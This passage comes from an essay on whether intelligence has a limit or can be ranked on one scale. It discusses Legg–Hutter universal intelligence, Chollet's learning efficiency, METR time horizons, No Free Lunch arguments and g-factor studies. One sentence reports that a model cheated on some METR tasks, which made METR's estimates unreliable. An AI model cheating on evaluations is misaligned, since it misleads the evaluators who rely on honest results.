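A measure of intelligence that could apply to machines far more intelligent than people can't rely on ranking them among people. The best-known attempt at such a measure is *Universal Intelligence*, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007). After reviewing dozens of definitions by psychologists, they proposed that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that perceives and acts, and an environment is whatever it interacts with, such as a game, a maze or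 a market. The environment also sends the agent rewards, which represent success at a goal.

They turned this into a formula:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) · *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in *E*

The terms are:

- *π* is the agent, and Υ(*π*) is its intelligence.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could produce, as long as the total reward never exceeds 1.
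- *K*(*μ*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on some chosen reference machine.
- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the weight of the environment. Every extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count the most.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.

If there were only three environments, with shortest programs of 1, 2 and 3 bits, their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. An agent with expected rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 would score 0.45 + 0.125 + 0.025 = 0.6. An agent that earned the full reward in all three would score 0.875.

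The score can't exceed 1, even with infinitely many environments. If you write a program by tossing a coin for each bit, the chance of getting one particular program of length *K* is 2^(−*K*). Legg and Hutter use a type of machine on which no complete program is the beginning of another, so a series of tosses can never produce two different programs. The chances of all the programs therefore add up to at most 1, and so do the weights. Since the reward in each environment is also at most 1, the score can't be higher than that. The best possible score is below 1, because in some environments there is no reward no matter what the agent does.

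Hutter had already described an ideal agent, AIXI. At each step AIXI considers every environment that fits what it has observed so far, gives each the weight 2^(−*K*(*μ*)), and takes the action with the highest expected reward. The formula for universal intelligence uses the same weights, so AIXI has the maximum score by definition.

No computer can run AIXI, because AIXI would have to know the shortest program for every environment, and no general method can find shortest programs. To be sure that a program is the shortest, we would have to rule out every shorter one, including those still running that might yet produce the right output. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide in all cases whether another program will ever stop. The measure has the same problem. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes it as "only asymptotically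 computable", which makes it hard to turn into a practical test.

So Legg and Hutter's measure gives the critics a proven upper limit, but it doesn't show that this limit is near the human level, because nobody knows what a human would score. Machines with nearly equal high scores could also differ greatly in ability. An environment whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long has a weight of less than 10^(−301) in the score. Suppose two machines did equally well everywhere else, but in that environment one could cure every disease and the other could cure none. Their scores would be the same to 300 decimal places.

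AIXI wouldn't be all-knowing either. If it had to guess the result of a fair coin toss, it would be wrong half the time. Ord says any optimal reasoner would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". He adds that an intelligence explosion might stop well below the limits of intelligence, in which case separate explosions could end at different levels.

The computer scientist Hector Zenil puts superintelligence at the top of a bounded scale, which contradicts the critics' first premise. In an interview with Nautilus, *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), he defines it as a system that is flawless at picking out the key features of data and at making predictions "where predictions are possible", so failing to predict random events doesn't count against it. This definition is much stricter than Bostrom's, since a machine could be far better than every human at science and still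 make occasional mistakes.

### How the reference machine and speed affect the score

The Kolmogorov complexity of an environment depends on the reference machine, because an environment that takes a long program on one machine may take a very short one on another. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter showed that this dependence is a serious problem for this measure of intelligence, although mathematicians often treat it as harmless because switching machines changes all the complexities by at most a fixed number of bits.

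Under Legg–Hutter intelligence, a program that prints 0 forever can be almost as intelligent as anything can be, if we choose the right reference machine. The machine's shortest program must produce an environment that gives an agent full reward as long as it prints only 0, and no reward once it does anything else, and that environment must have almost all the weight. Leike and Hutter proved that we can do the same for any agent that a computer can run. They also showed that an AIXI built for one reference machine can have close to the lowest possible score on another, and concluded that Legg–Hutter intelligence is subjective.

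The limit is 1 for every reference machine, but an agent's distance from that limit depends on which machine is used. The measure alone therefore can't show whether people are near the limit. It is sensible to use a natural reference machine, one with no strange environments built in, but there is no agreed test of what makes a machine natural.

The weights are also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter justify them with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* welcomes their idea of relating intelligence to performance in many environments, but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor. Without that justification, someone could weight the environments differently and get a different ranking of agents.

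Speed makes no difference to a universal intelligence score, because the agent and the environment take turns and the environment does not change until the agent acts. A human mind running a thousand times faster would get the same score as ours, although Bostrom would call it a speed superintelligence. An upper limit on this score is therefore not a limit on superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

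In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, a commentary on Chalmers's paper, Hutter (2012) distinguishes numerical intelligence, such as an IQ score, from real intelligence, which is what we would intuitively recognise as intelligence. To explore how faster computers would affect intelligence, he imagines a society of software minds living in a simulated world. If the minds and their world sped up by the same factor, nobody inside could notice. People outside would see thinking speed up, and for a time perhaps see intelligence increase, but they would soon be unable to follow what was going on.

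Hutter argues that a society short of memory has a reason to compress its data, and perfectly compressed data looks the same as random noise, so the most advanced minds might look like noise to us. He asks whether an intelligence explosion has really happened if neither the society's members nor outside observers experience one.

That worry seems overstated for Bostrom's purposes, because people outside could still check results. If the software minds sent us a correct proof of a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for a century, we would have some evidence of their ability, even if we didn't know how they found it. Hutter himself accepts that they could communicate with us in slow motion for a while.

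Like Chalmers, Hutter doesn't expect physics to allow infinite intelligence. But he points out that today's computers are extremely far from the physical limits, so turning the whole planet into the best possible computer would still create a vastly different world.

### Chollet's conversion ratio

Legg and Hutter discuss whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The adult can do more, but the child may learn faster. Legg and Hutter's measure depends on both ability and learning speed, since an agent has to learn about its environment to do well in it. Another approach measures only how efficiently a system learns.

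François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, takes that approach. Chollet is an AI researcher who had argued against the possibility of an intelligence explosion in an essay two years earlier. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. Leaving out some details, his formula averages the following over the tasks:

skill reached × difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

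Prior knowledge is whatever the system starts with, including anything its designers built in. On this definition, a person who masters a new game in an afternoon is more intelligent than a program that needs a million practice games to play equally well. A chess program can be unbeatable and have hardly any intelligence, because its skill came from its training data and its programmers. Palermo (2021) notes that Chollet also describes intelligence as a "conversion ratio" between what a system already has and the skills it ends up with.

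In 2026 Chollet used the same phrase in a post about the limits of intelligence. Alex Towell quotes and replies to the post in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. Chollet thinks a conversion ratio has an optimum, so people are wrong to treat intelligence as an unbounded quantity like height and imagine a future AI with an IQ of 10,000. He compares increasing intelligence to "making the ball rounder" rather than making a tower taller, because once the ball is nearly round, further improvements hardly matter. By Towell's account, Chollet thinks human intelligence is already close to the optimum.

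A guessing game shows why learning efficiency might have a maximum. Suppose a learner has to find the right rule among 1,024 equally likely ones by asking yes-or-no questions. Each answer can at best halve the number of remaining rules, so even a perfect learner needs ten questions (2^10 = 1,024). A learner that tests the rules one at a time needs about 512 on average. If we measure efficiency as 10 divided by the average number of questions, the perfect learner scores 100% and the slower one scores about 2%.

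In real life, the optimum is harder to define. In the formula, the difficulty of generalising is a ratio of the lengths of two shortest programs. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, shows that this ratio depends heavily on the programming language. If the two lengths are 1 and 100 in one language, the ratio is 1/100. In another language where every program is a million bits longer, they are 1,000,001 and 1,000,100, so the ratio is almost 1 and the same task goes from very easy to almost as hard as possible. Leike and Hutter found much the same problem.

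Gurevich doesn't think it is fatal, because he regards the mathematics as inspiration for Chollet's approach, not its foundation. He likes the idea of measuring how efficiently a system learns, but doubts that everything we mean by intelligence reduces to learning efficiency. He also reports that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model corresponds to.

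### Whether people are near the optimum

The existence of an optimum doesn't show that humans are near it. The efficiency of an engine is also a conversion ratio, and it can never exceed 100%. That limit already applied in 1712, when the first commercial steam engines turned about 1% of the energy in their coal into useful work. The best gas-fired power stations today reach over 60%.

Towell cites human scores on ARC, a set of visual puzzles that Chollet designed to test learning from a few examples, as real evidence for Chollet's view. People score about 85%. Towell says that AI systems score significantly lower, but this is no longer true on the original version of the test. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5%. This doesn't prove that the model learns more efficiently than people do, because the score doesn't measure how much data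 the model needed beforehand.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole* estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens (words or parts of words) between birth and adulthood. Developers train the leading AI models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times as many as a person encounters, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times as many.

This is good evidence that people learn language far more efficiently than current AI models. The comparison is a bit less one-sided than it looks, because the estimate leaves out everything people see and touch, and whatever evolution built into their brains, which Chollet would count as prior knowledge. More importantly, it compares people with today's models, not with the best possible learner. In the guessing game, someone who needs 100 questions does much better than a machine that needs 512, but still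 uses ten times as many as the optimum.

Nobody seems to have measured how far people are from the optimum on the tasks that matter, so Chollet's claim that they are already close to it is a guess. Towell identifies the optimum with Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data and favours short ones. AIXI relies on the same idea, and no computer can run either.

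Towell accepts the claim for learning efficiency but denies that it makes people nearly optimal in general. He takes the "no free lunch" theorem to show that an algorithm that is good at one class of problems must be bad at another. Evolution may have made us good learners for the problems our ancestors faced, such as keeping track of a small group, and poor learners for others. He is right that the best way to learn depends on which problems come up. But the theorem covers all logically possible problems, most of which look like random noise that nobody would want to predict, so it doesn't show that we are poor at any problem we care about.

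Towell's argument about working memory is more persuasive. Chollet says that people can get most of machines' advantages in speed, memory and recall from tools. Towell replies that a notebook lets us store 500 variables, but we can still think about only seven or so at once. Five hundred variables form 124,750 pairs, so a person who checked one pair every ten seconds would need about two weeks without sleep to check them all. A computer could check them for us, but then the computer would be finding the pattern instead of the person.

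Towell's example is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Scientists had worked on the problem for decades, with supercomputers, and could not solve it. AlphaFold shows that a machine can far outperform people without a better conversion ratio than theirs. It learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had already worked out, so its success is not evidence of efficient learning.

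Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, which depends on more than the ratio. Suppose two perfect learners in the guessing game both need ten questions, but one asks a question every minute and the other asks a thousand every second. The slow one finds the rule in ten minutes, and the fast one finds it in a hundredth of a second. If Chollet is right that there is an optimum and that we are close to it, he has ruled out machines that learn much more from the same evidence, but not a speed superintelligence or a machine that learns from far more evidence.

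People who expect superintelligence can agree that intelligence, unlike height, is not a single quantity. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns about the dangers of superintelligence, and its companion page *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* says that intelligence isn't one. The page also grants that more computing hardware won't always make an AI smarter, but maintains that there are levels of intelligence that AI hasn't reached.

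### Measures without an upper limit

Other measures have no highest score. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, defines the "intelligence density" of a system as

*I*(*S*) = log₂ *N*(*S*) / *C*(*S*)

Here *N*(*S*) is the number of independent outputs that the system *S* can produce, and *C*(*S*) is the number of bits needed to describe *S*. Outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help predict another. A rock scores about zero because it does nearly the same thing whatever happens to it.

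Choi wants to separate knowing from memorising. Somebody could multiply using a huge table of answers or the method taught at school. The table has to grow to cover longer numbers, and its density falls towards zero. The school method stays the same length however long the numbers are. Since log₂ *N* grows in proportion to the number of digits, doubling the digits roughly doubles the method's density. For Choi, a system knows a subject if its density grows without limit like this.

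On Choi's measure, a description of long multiplication already has unbounded intelligence. The method stays the same, but its density grows because the problems get bigger. (A real calculator eventually runs out of memory, but Choi treats such restrictions as engineering constraints.) For a fixed task, an XOR gate, a simple electronic component with a four-bit description and two possible outputs, has a density of 0.25. That is higher than the density of a human brain, which takes about 10^14 bits to describe. Choi compares density to temperature, noting that a small flame can be hotter than a large room that contains much more heat.

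That is a reasonable defence of the measure, but it means that density has little to do with superintelligence. Unbounded intelligence does not guarantee that superintelligence is possible unless a higher score means better performance across many domains.

Chess ratings and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests, also have no highest possible value. The open-ended measure cited most often in debates about AI progress is probably the time horizon, from the non-profit research group METR. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it has a 50% chance of completing. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025.

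The time horizon has the advantage of being on a ratio scale, so it makes sense to say that GPT-5's was about sixty times as long as GPT-4's. How much AI models have improved may also depend on the measure. According to Dwarkesh Podcast, they probably haven't become much more efficient learners over the last few years, and most of their progress came from more and better data. If so, they improved enormously on METR's measure but hardly at all on Chollet's.

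But the time horizon is a rescaled success rate, so it has the same weaknesses. METR estimates how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the time horizon is the task length at which that chance reaches 50%. If a model succeeds at nearly every task in the test, its chance of success doesn't fall to 50% within the range of lengths tested, and the estimate depends on guesses about longer tasks. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

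These estimates can be unreliable. The next month, METR's estimates for OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending only on how METR scored the attempts in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider the results robust.

METR could extend the scale much further by timing people on projects that take weeks or months. But a task has a human working time only if a person can finish it, so the time horizon could not measure a machine's ability to do things that no human could do in any amount of time.

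## Whether there is one general ability that can be increased

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence and Chollet's each give a system a single score. Kelly doubts that a single score can represent intelligence, because he thinks intelligence consists of many separate abilities. If he is right, "smarter than humans" may have no clear meaning, and there may be no single ability for engineers to increase.

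### Kelly's objection to the ladder

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom draws intelligence as a line. The Intrinsic Perspective describes it as a continuum from mice, past Einstein, to a nearly omniscient AI. In The Technium, Kelly compares this picture to the decibel scale of loudness, on which we can easily imagine a sound louder than any we have heard.

He also thinks the idea of a ladder of intelligence repeats the mistake in the old idea that evolution is a ladder with humans at the top. Every living species has an equally long history of successful reproduction, so in his view cockroaches are as highly evolved as we are. He doubts that anyone could rank eight very different animals by intelligence, among them an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a gorilla, and says there is no scientific evidence that such an order exists.

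This is probably right for such a mixed group, but less so for close relatives. *Do Some Taxa Have Better Domain-General Cognition than Others?* (Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson, 2006) combined many studies of primates and found that some groups, especially the great apes, tended to do better than others on quite different tests.

Kelly would place possible minds in a space with many dimensions instead of ranking them on a single ladder. In his account, deduction, spatial reasoning, short-term memory and many other abilities each have their own scale, and each scale has a limit. He puts human intelligence in a corner of this space, because evolution adapted it to help one species survive on one planet. He argues that a mind that tried to do everything would do many jobs adequately but would not excel at any, like a Swiss army knife.

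A machine could be far ahead of us on every dimension of intelligence even if there were many dimensions and each had a limit. Suppose there are 100 dimensions with ten levels each. That allows 10^100 kinds of mind, all of them finite, and one of them is at the top level on every dimension. To rule out that mind and the many others that surpass us on every dimension, Kelly has to rely on trade-offs between dimensions.

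### Chilson and Schwitzgebel on strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue more carefully against the linear model, their name for the view that we can rank all intelligent beings, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. Bostrom seems to accept this view when he writes that today's best AI is below humans on "any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability". Genewein and colleagues also place machines on one continuum.

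Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that "human-level", the usual reference point on a scale of intelligence, is a poor standard. It shifts, since people stopped treating chess as a pinnacle of intellect once machines mastered it. It is also vague, because giving an overall score means dividing mental work into types of task and deciding how much each counts. For any set of weights, they argue, another is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

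They also think the standard may unfairly favour what humans happen to be good at. We can't detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads, and most of our plans would fail at once in the deep sea. A server in a desert without electricity would also be useless, but we wouldn't conclude that its software is unintelligent.

These problems would matter less if a single measurable ability lay behind success at all kinds of tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that one does. For example, picking out objects in a cluttered room takes a lot of complex processing, but it isn't obvious that this is part of the same ability as solving verbal puzzles. Leaving vision out of general intelligence would exclude much of what human brains do, but if we include it, we have to decide how much it counts.

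They don't conclude that general intelligence is unreal. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and say that it is more general when it works across a wider range of goals and environments. By this definition, general intelligence is a matter of degree, but it varies along so many dimensions that any single number used to represent it would be arbitrary.

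The philosopher Susan Schneider describes savant systems, which far exceed people at some tasks and fall below them at others. She includes chatbots, which are much more general than a chess program but make mistakes that few adults would. To match an ordinary person exactly, a chatbot would have to lose some abilities as well as gain others. Schneider warns that if we treat a machine that acts just like us as the sign that superintelligence is near, we may wait too long.

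Chilson and Schwitzgebel call a mind "familiar" to the extent that it thinks like us, and "strange" to the extent that it doesn't. Strange minds make mistakes that people wouldn't. For example, an image classifier may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Critics often treat such errors as proof that the classifier understands nothing, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody regards that as proof that we lack general intelligence. The same reply applies to Pinker's example of a program that described a plane crash as a parked aeroplane. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also apply this reasoning to successes, so a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a machine has broad abilities.

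Their prediction about superintelligence is less convincing. They think we will probably keep some areas of strength as long as machines have a different architecture from ours. A different architecture is a good reason to expect a different pattern of strengths, but machines could still be better than us at everything. Calculators, for example, work quite differently from brains and are better than us at every kind of arithmetic. Even if people did keep a few advantages, Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires superiority only in "virtually all" domains.

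They also point out that intelligence can't grow exponentially if it has no linear order, because there is nothing to plot on the vertical axis. This is a fair criticism of the phrase "intelligence explosion". But Good's argument could be restated using only the ability to design better machines, which is narrower than general intelligence and might be easier to measure.

### Better on every dimension

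Felten accepts for the sake of argument that intelligence has many dimensions, but denies that this makes "smarter than humans" meaningless. His example in the Princeton CITP post is playing centre field in baseball, which requires running, throwing, judging pitches and hitting with accuracy and power. Every centre fielder in the major leagues is much better than he is at each of these skills, so they are all better centre fielders than he is, however the skills are weighted.

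The made-up scores below, out of 100, show when weights matter. In the last column, grasping counts for 70% of the total, language for 20% and arithmetic for 10%.

| | Language | Arithmetic | Grasping objects | Equal weights | Mostly grasping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 70 | 20 | 90 | 60 | 79 |
| Machine A | 80 | 100 | 10 | 63 | 33 |
| Machine B | 95 | 100 | 96 | 97 | 96 |

Whether Machine A is more intelligent than the person depends on the weights, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect. Machine B beats the person whatever positive weights we choose, because it is better at everything. If *h*ᵢ is the best human performance in domain *i* and *m*ᵢ is the machine's, all we need is

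*m*ᵢ > *h*ᵢ for every *i*.

We can say that one mind is more intelligent than another when it is better at everything. This rule can't rank every pair of minds. People and squirrels, for example, each do some things better, so the rule ranks neither above the other.

A reader of Felten's post objected that we know which skills make a good centre fielder, but not which ones make up intelligence. This matters less if the machine is better at every task we can think of, because then the way we group the tasks makes no difference. It matters more under Bostrom's definition, which requires the machine to be better in only "virtually all" domains. If a machine were worse than people only at comforting a grieving friend, we could call that one exception among thousands or a failure in one of the most important parts of human life. The definition also requires that the machine "greatly exceeds" people,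 so we need some idea of what a large difference is within each domain, though we never have to compare a gain in one domain with a loss in another.

Felten expects machines to overtake us on more and more dimensions of intelligence, with no single date on which they become more intelligent than us. They had already overtaken us on some dimensions when he wrote.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

Kelly supports his claim about trade-offs with an engineer's maxim. Other critics cite a mathematical result that David Wolpert and William Macready proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). The result concerns search problems, in which a program tries candidate solutions one at a time to find a good one.

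A problem *f* gives a value to each of a finite number of candidates, and there is a finite number of possible values. A search method *a* chooses which candidate to try next, based on the values it has found so far, and never tries the same candidate twice. Let *d* be a list of the values found in the first *m* tries. Then for any two methods *a*₁ and *a*₂, and any list *d*,

Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂), summed over every possible problem *f*.

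If we count every possible problem equally, all methods are equally likely to find any given list of values. Any measure of success that depends only on those values is therefore the same, on average, for every method.

Suppose there are three boxes, A, B and C, each of which either contains a coin or is empty. We may open two. The simple method always opens A and then B. The flexible method opens A, then opens B if A had a coin and C if it didn't. There are eight possible arrangements:

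| Boxes with a coin | Coins found by simple method | Coins found by flexible method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| B and C | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 2 | 2 |
| A, B and C | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 8 |

The flexible method wins when only C has a coin and loses when only B does. Each method finds one coin on average, and no other method could do better.

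Suppose we learn that whoever hid the coins never leaves B as the only box with a coin. Seven arrangements remain, and across them the flexible method finds eight coins in total while the simple method finds seven. The tie depended on treating all eight arrangements as equally likely.

The assumption that all eight arrangements are equally likely is much stranger than it looks. C has a coin in half of them, whatever is in A and B, so we learn nothing about C by opening A and B. If there were a million boxes and we had found all but one empty, the last would still have an even chance of containing a coin. Nobody could learn from experience in a world like that, so a human brain would do no better than random guessing.

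Most logically possible problems are close to random noise. Of all the tables with 1,000 yes-or-no entries, for example, fewer than one in 10^30 can be described in under 900 bits, because there are far fewer short descriptions than tables. The problems people care about usually have regularities, such as objects that keep their shape or grammar that works the same way in every sentence. The theorem allows a mind to be better than ours at all the problems people care about, provided that it does worse on enough of the noise, where doing worse wouldn't matter to anyone.

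### How Bentley and Hoel use the theorem

Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, spoke at a European Parliament debate in October 2017. According to the summary by STOA (2017), the Parliament's technology assessment unit, he argued that AI is good at specific tasks but will never have enough general intelligence to be a serious threat to humanity. He gave his reasons in an essay in the Parliament's collection *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* (2018).

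Bentley takes the theorem to mean that the most effective intelligence needs a new algorithm for each new problem. He says no structure suits every problem, so engineers can make an AI more intelligent only by inventing new structures one at a time and adding them without damaging the old ones. He observed that no existing AI could use one method to process speech, drive a car, learn a complex video game and wash dishes.

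The theorem proves only that no algorithm is best on all possible problems. One algorithm could still be very good at all the problems on Bentley's list, if those problems share enough structure. In 2022 Google DeepMind described Gato, a single neural network that could chat, caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. It was far from superhuman at most of these tasks, but it did them all with the same method and the same stored numbers.

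Bentley himself says that a human brain handles such tasks with different combinations of many specialised structures. This may well be true. If so, a collection of specialised structures can have general intelligence, because the human brain does. The need for many structures makes a general machine hard to build but not impossible.

Bentley separately argues that engineers have to test each new design on everything it might meet, so the time they need may grow exponentially with intelligence. For example, an AI that recognises ten colours can distinguish ten kinds of item. If it also recognises ten shades, it can distinguish 100, and with 100 such features it can distinguish 10^100. However, nothing, including the human brain, has ever been through 10^100 tests, since the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Evolution produced our brains by testing a tiny fraction of the possible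 cases, so exhaustive testing can't be necessary for human-level intelligence. Exhaustive testing might still be necessary before we could safely trust a machine, which is a reasonable but separate concern.

The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström, who was on the same panel, had answered this use of the theorem ten years earlier, in a dispute about biology. William Dembski, an advocate of intelligent design, had argued that the theorem makes it impossible for Darwinian evolution to find well-adapted organisms without help. In *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems*, Häggström (2007) replied that averaging over all possible problems assumes that similar DNA sequences are no more alike in fitness than unrelated ones. If that were true, changing a single letter of an animal's DNA would be as bad as replacing the whole sequence with random letters. But most single changes do little harm,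 so evolution can improve organisms in small steps. The same reply applies to Bentley, because the problems an AI faces are not a random sample of all possible problems either.

Hoel acknowledges in The Intrinsic Perspective that the theorem covers every possibility regardless of how likely it is, so he prefers not to rely on the mathematics. He instead proposes a broader "No Free Lunch principle" for evolution, learning and engineering, under which any improvement at one kind of problem makes a system worse at others.

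Hoel supports this view mainly by comparing superintelligence to a superorganism that is fitter in every environment than the fittest creature now living there. It would have to stand heat better than the bacteria at deep-sea vents, be tougher than a tardigrade and hunt better than a pack of orcas. We can define such an organism, but nobody could build it, and Hoel thinks the same is true of superintelligence. He also reports that when the AI researcher Julian Togelius and his colleagues tried different game-playing programs on a range of computer games, none did well at all of them.

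The analogy sets the standard too high, because the superorganism has to beat the best specialist in every environment, while a superintelligence only has to beat humans. A closer comparison would be a species that does better than one other species almost everywhere the other lives, which happens quite often. For example, grey squirrels have replaced red squirrels across most of England.

Hoel wrote the essay in 2017. In a later note, he accepts that individual AI systems now do well at several tasks, and he expects to see general AI equivalent to humans in his lifetime. He still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

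### How severe the trade-offs would have to be

Any finite machine will face some trade-offs. To see when they would rule out superintelligence, suppose a mind has two abilities whose sum can't exceed some limit. A person with a limit of 10 might have 5 of each. No mind with the same limit can beat that person at both, because gaining a point in one ability means losing a point in the other. But a mind with a limit of 100 could have 50 of each, which would make it ten times better at both even though it faces the same trade-off.

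Trade-offs would rule out superintelligence only if people were at or near the boundary of what is possible for them and machines faced roughly the same boundary. A reader of Hoel's essay questions the first condition by observing that humans outperform lizards at a huge variety of problems. Whatever trade-offs exist allowed that improvement, and they may also allow improvement beyond humans.

There is also good reason to think machines can have more resources than brains in some respects. A human brain uses about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull, while companies now build data centres that use more than 100 million watts. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* argues that Kelly and Hoel confuse constraints on evolved brains with constraints on intelligence in general. More electricity doesn't automatically make a better mind. Some abilities might conflict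 however many resources are available, and critics could strengthen their case by identifying an important pair that does.

Even if Kelly's maxim that a general-purpose device can't outperform specialised ones had no exceptions, it would not show that superintelligence is impossible. A general AI that always lost to the best chess program could still beat every human at chess, since humans are not specialised chess machines either.

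The Swiss army knife is also a poor model for software. Its tools have to share one handle, so each is smaller and more awkward than a separate tool would be. A computer can store a translation program and a chess program and run whichever it needs. Storing both takes more space but makes neither program worse. Kelly might reply that this is a collection of machines, not one entity. But if a program reliably sent each problem to the right specialized program, users would have little reason to care about that distinction.

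Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy give a similar answer to people who think intelligence is only a messy collection of rules of thumb, each for a particular task. They say a machine that had mastered all of our rules of thumb would still be dangerous. Such a collection would have more trouble with a task that none of its parts was designed for. People often combine skills in new ways, and a superintelligence would have to do this better than we do.

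### LeCun and Hassabis

Two leading AI researchers argued in public in December 2025 about whether even people have general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both sides. LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that the term "general intelligence" makes no sense because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, and human intelligence is highly specialised. He called our belief that we are general "simply an illusion". He said "we suck" at chess because we can't remember enough positions to search through them as a computer does.

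Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that, because of the No Free Lunch theorem, any finite system must specialise to some extent in the kind of problem it learns from. But he said that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, so in theory, with enough time, memory and data, they could learn anything computable.

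This argument from Turing machines doesn't establish general intelligence, because a cheap laptop with unlimited time and memory could also carry out any computation without being generally intelligent. Kelly made much the same objection in 2017, writing that no real computer has infinite time or memory and that time makes a huge difference in practice.

The Decoder reports a better argument from Hassabis. He said it was amazing that people had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Evolution can't have adapted us specially to aircraft design, so our abilities must extend well beyond the problems that shaped them. This is evidence of generality in the sense that Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow, as a matter of range and degree.

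The disagreement is partly about words. LeCun and Hassabis agree that nothing is good at all possible tasks, but LeCun does not draw Kelly's conclusion from this. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes him as saying that machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent". Machines that did so by a wide margin would be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition, whether or not anyone called their intelligence general.

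### What correlations between tests show

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman reported this in 1904, in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*. Among pupils at an English school, he found a correlation of 0.83 between rank in Classics and in French, 0.70 between Classics and mathematics, and 0.40 between musical ability and skill at telling pitches apart. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. He proposed that a single general factor, which he called *g*, contributes to performance on all such tests.

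Later studies have repeatedly found positive correlations, in many countries and with many kinds of test. The general factor typically accounts for about 40% to 50% of the differences between people's scores on a varied set of tests. These findings are strong evidence against the view that human mental abilities are unrelated. But the general factor leaves about half of the differences unexplained, so the findings are compatible with intelligence having many dimensions.

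Researchers have found similar patterns in language models. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-like Capabilities in Large Language Models*, analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests and found that they were positively correlated, with a general factor. Models with more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) tended to score higher on this factor, though with diminishing returns. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, analysed the results of 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling, fitted the results better than one.

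The research organisation Epoch AI goes further and summarises each model in one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the difficulty of the test, and *s* is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. Epoch estimates all three together from the results of many models on many tests, so it can compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results connect the tests they did take. It estimates *C* at 125.8 for GPT-4 and 150 for GPT-5. The scale's zero point is a convention, so these numbers don't mean GPT-5 is 19% more capable than GPT-4.

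The index is a useful summary, but it can't show that capability has only one dimension, because Epoch's formula assumes that it does. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Epoch looked for further dimensions. The most important one after general capability separated models that were relatively good at long tasks with tools, but weak at vision and mathematics, from models with the opposite profile. Epoch called it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models fit the first profile most clearly.

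The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that a general factor wouldn't prove that one ability contributes to all the tests, even if it perfectly explained the correlations between them. Suppose there are three independent skills, *p*, *q* and *r*, that vary equally from person to person, and three tests. One test measures *p* + *q*, another *q* + *r*, and the last *p* + *r*. Any two tests share one skill, so every correlation is 0.5. A single factor explains these correlations perfectly, even though no skill contributes to all three tests.

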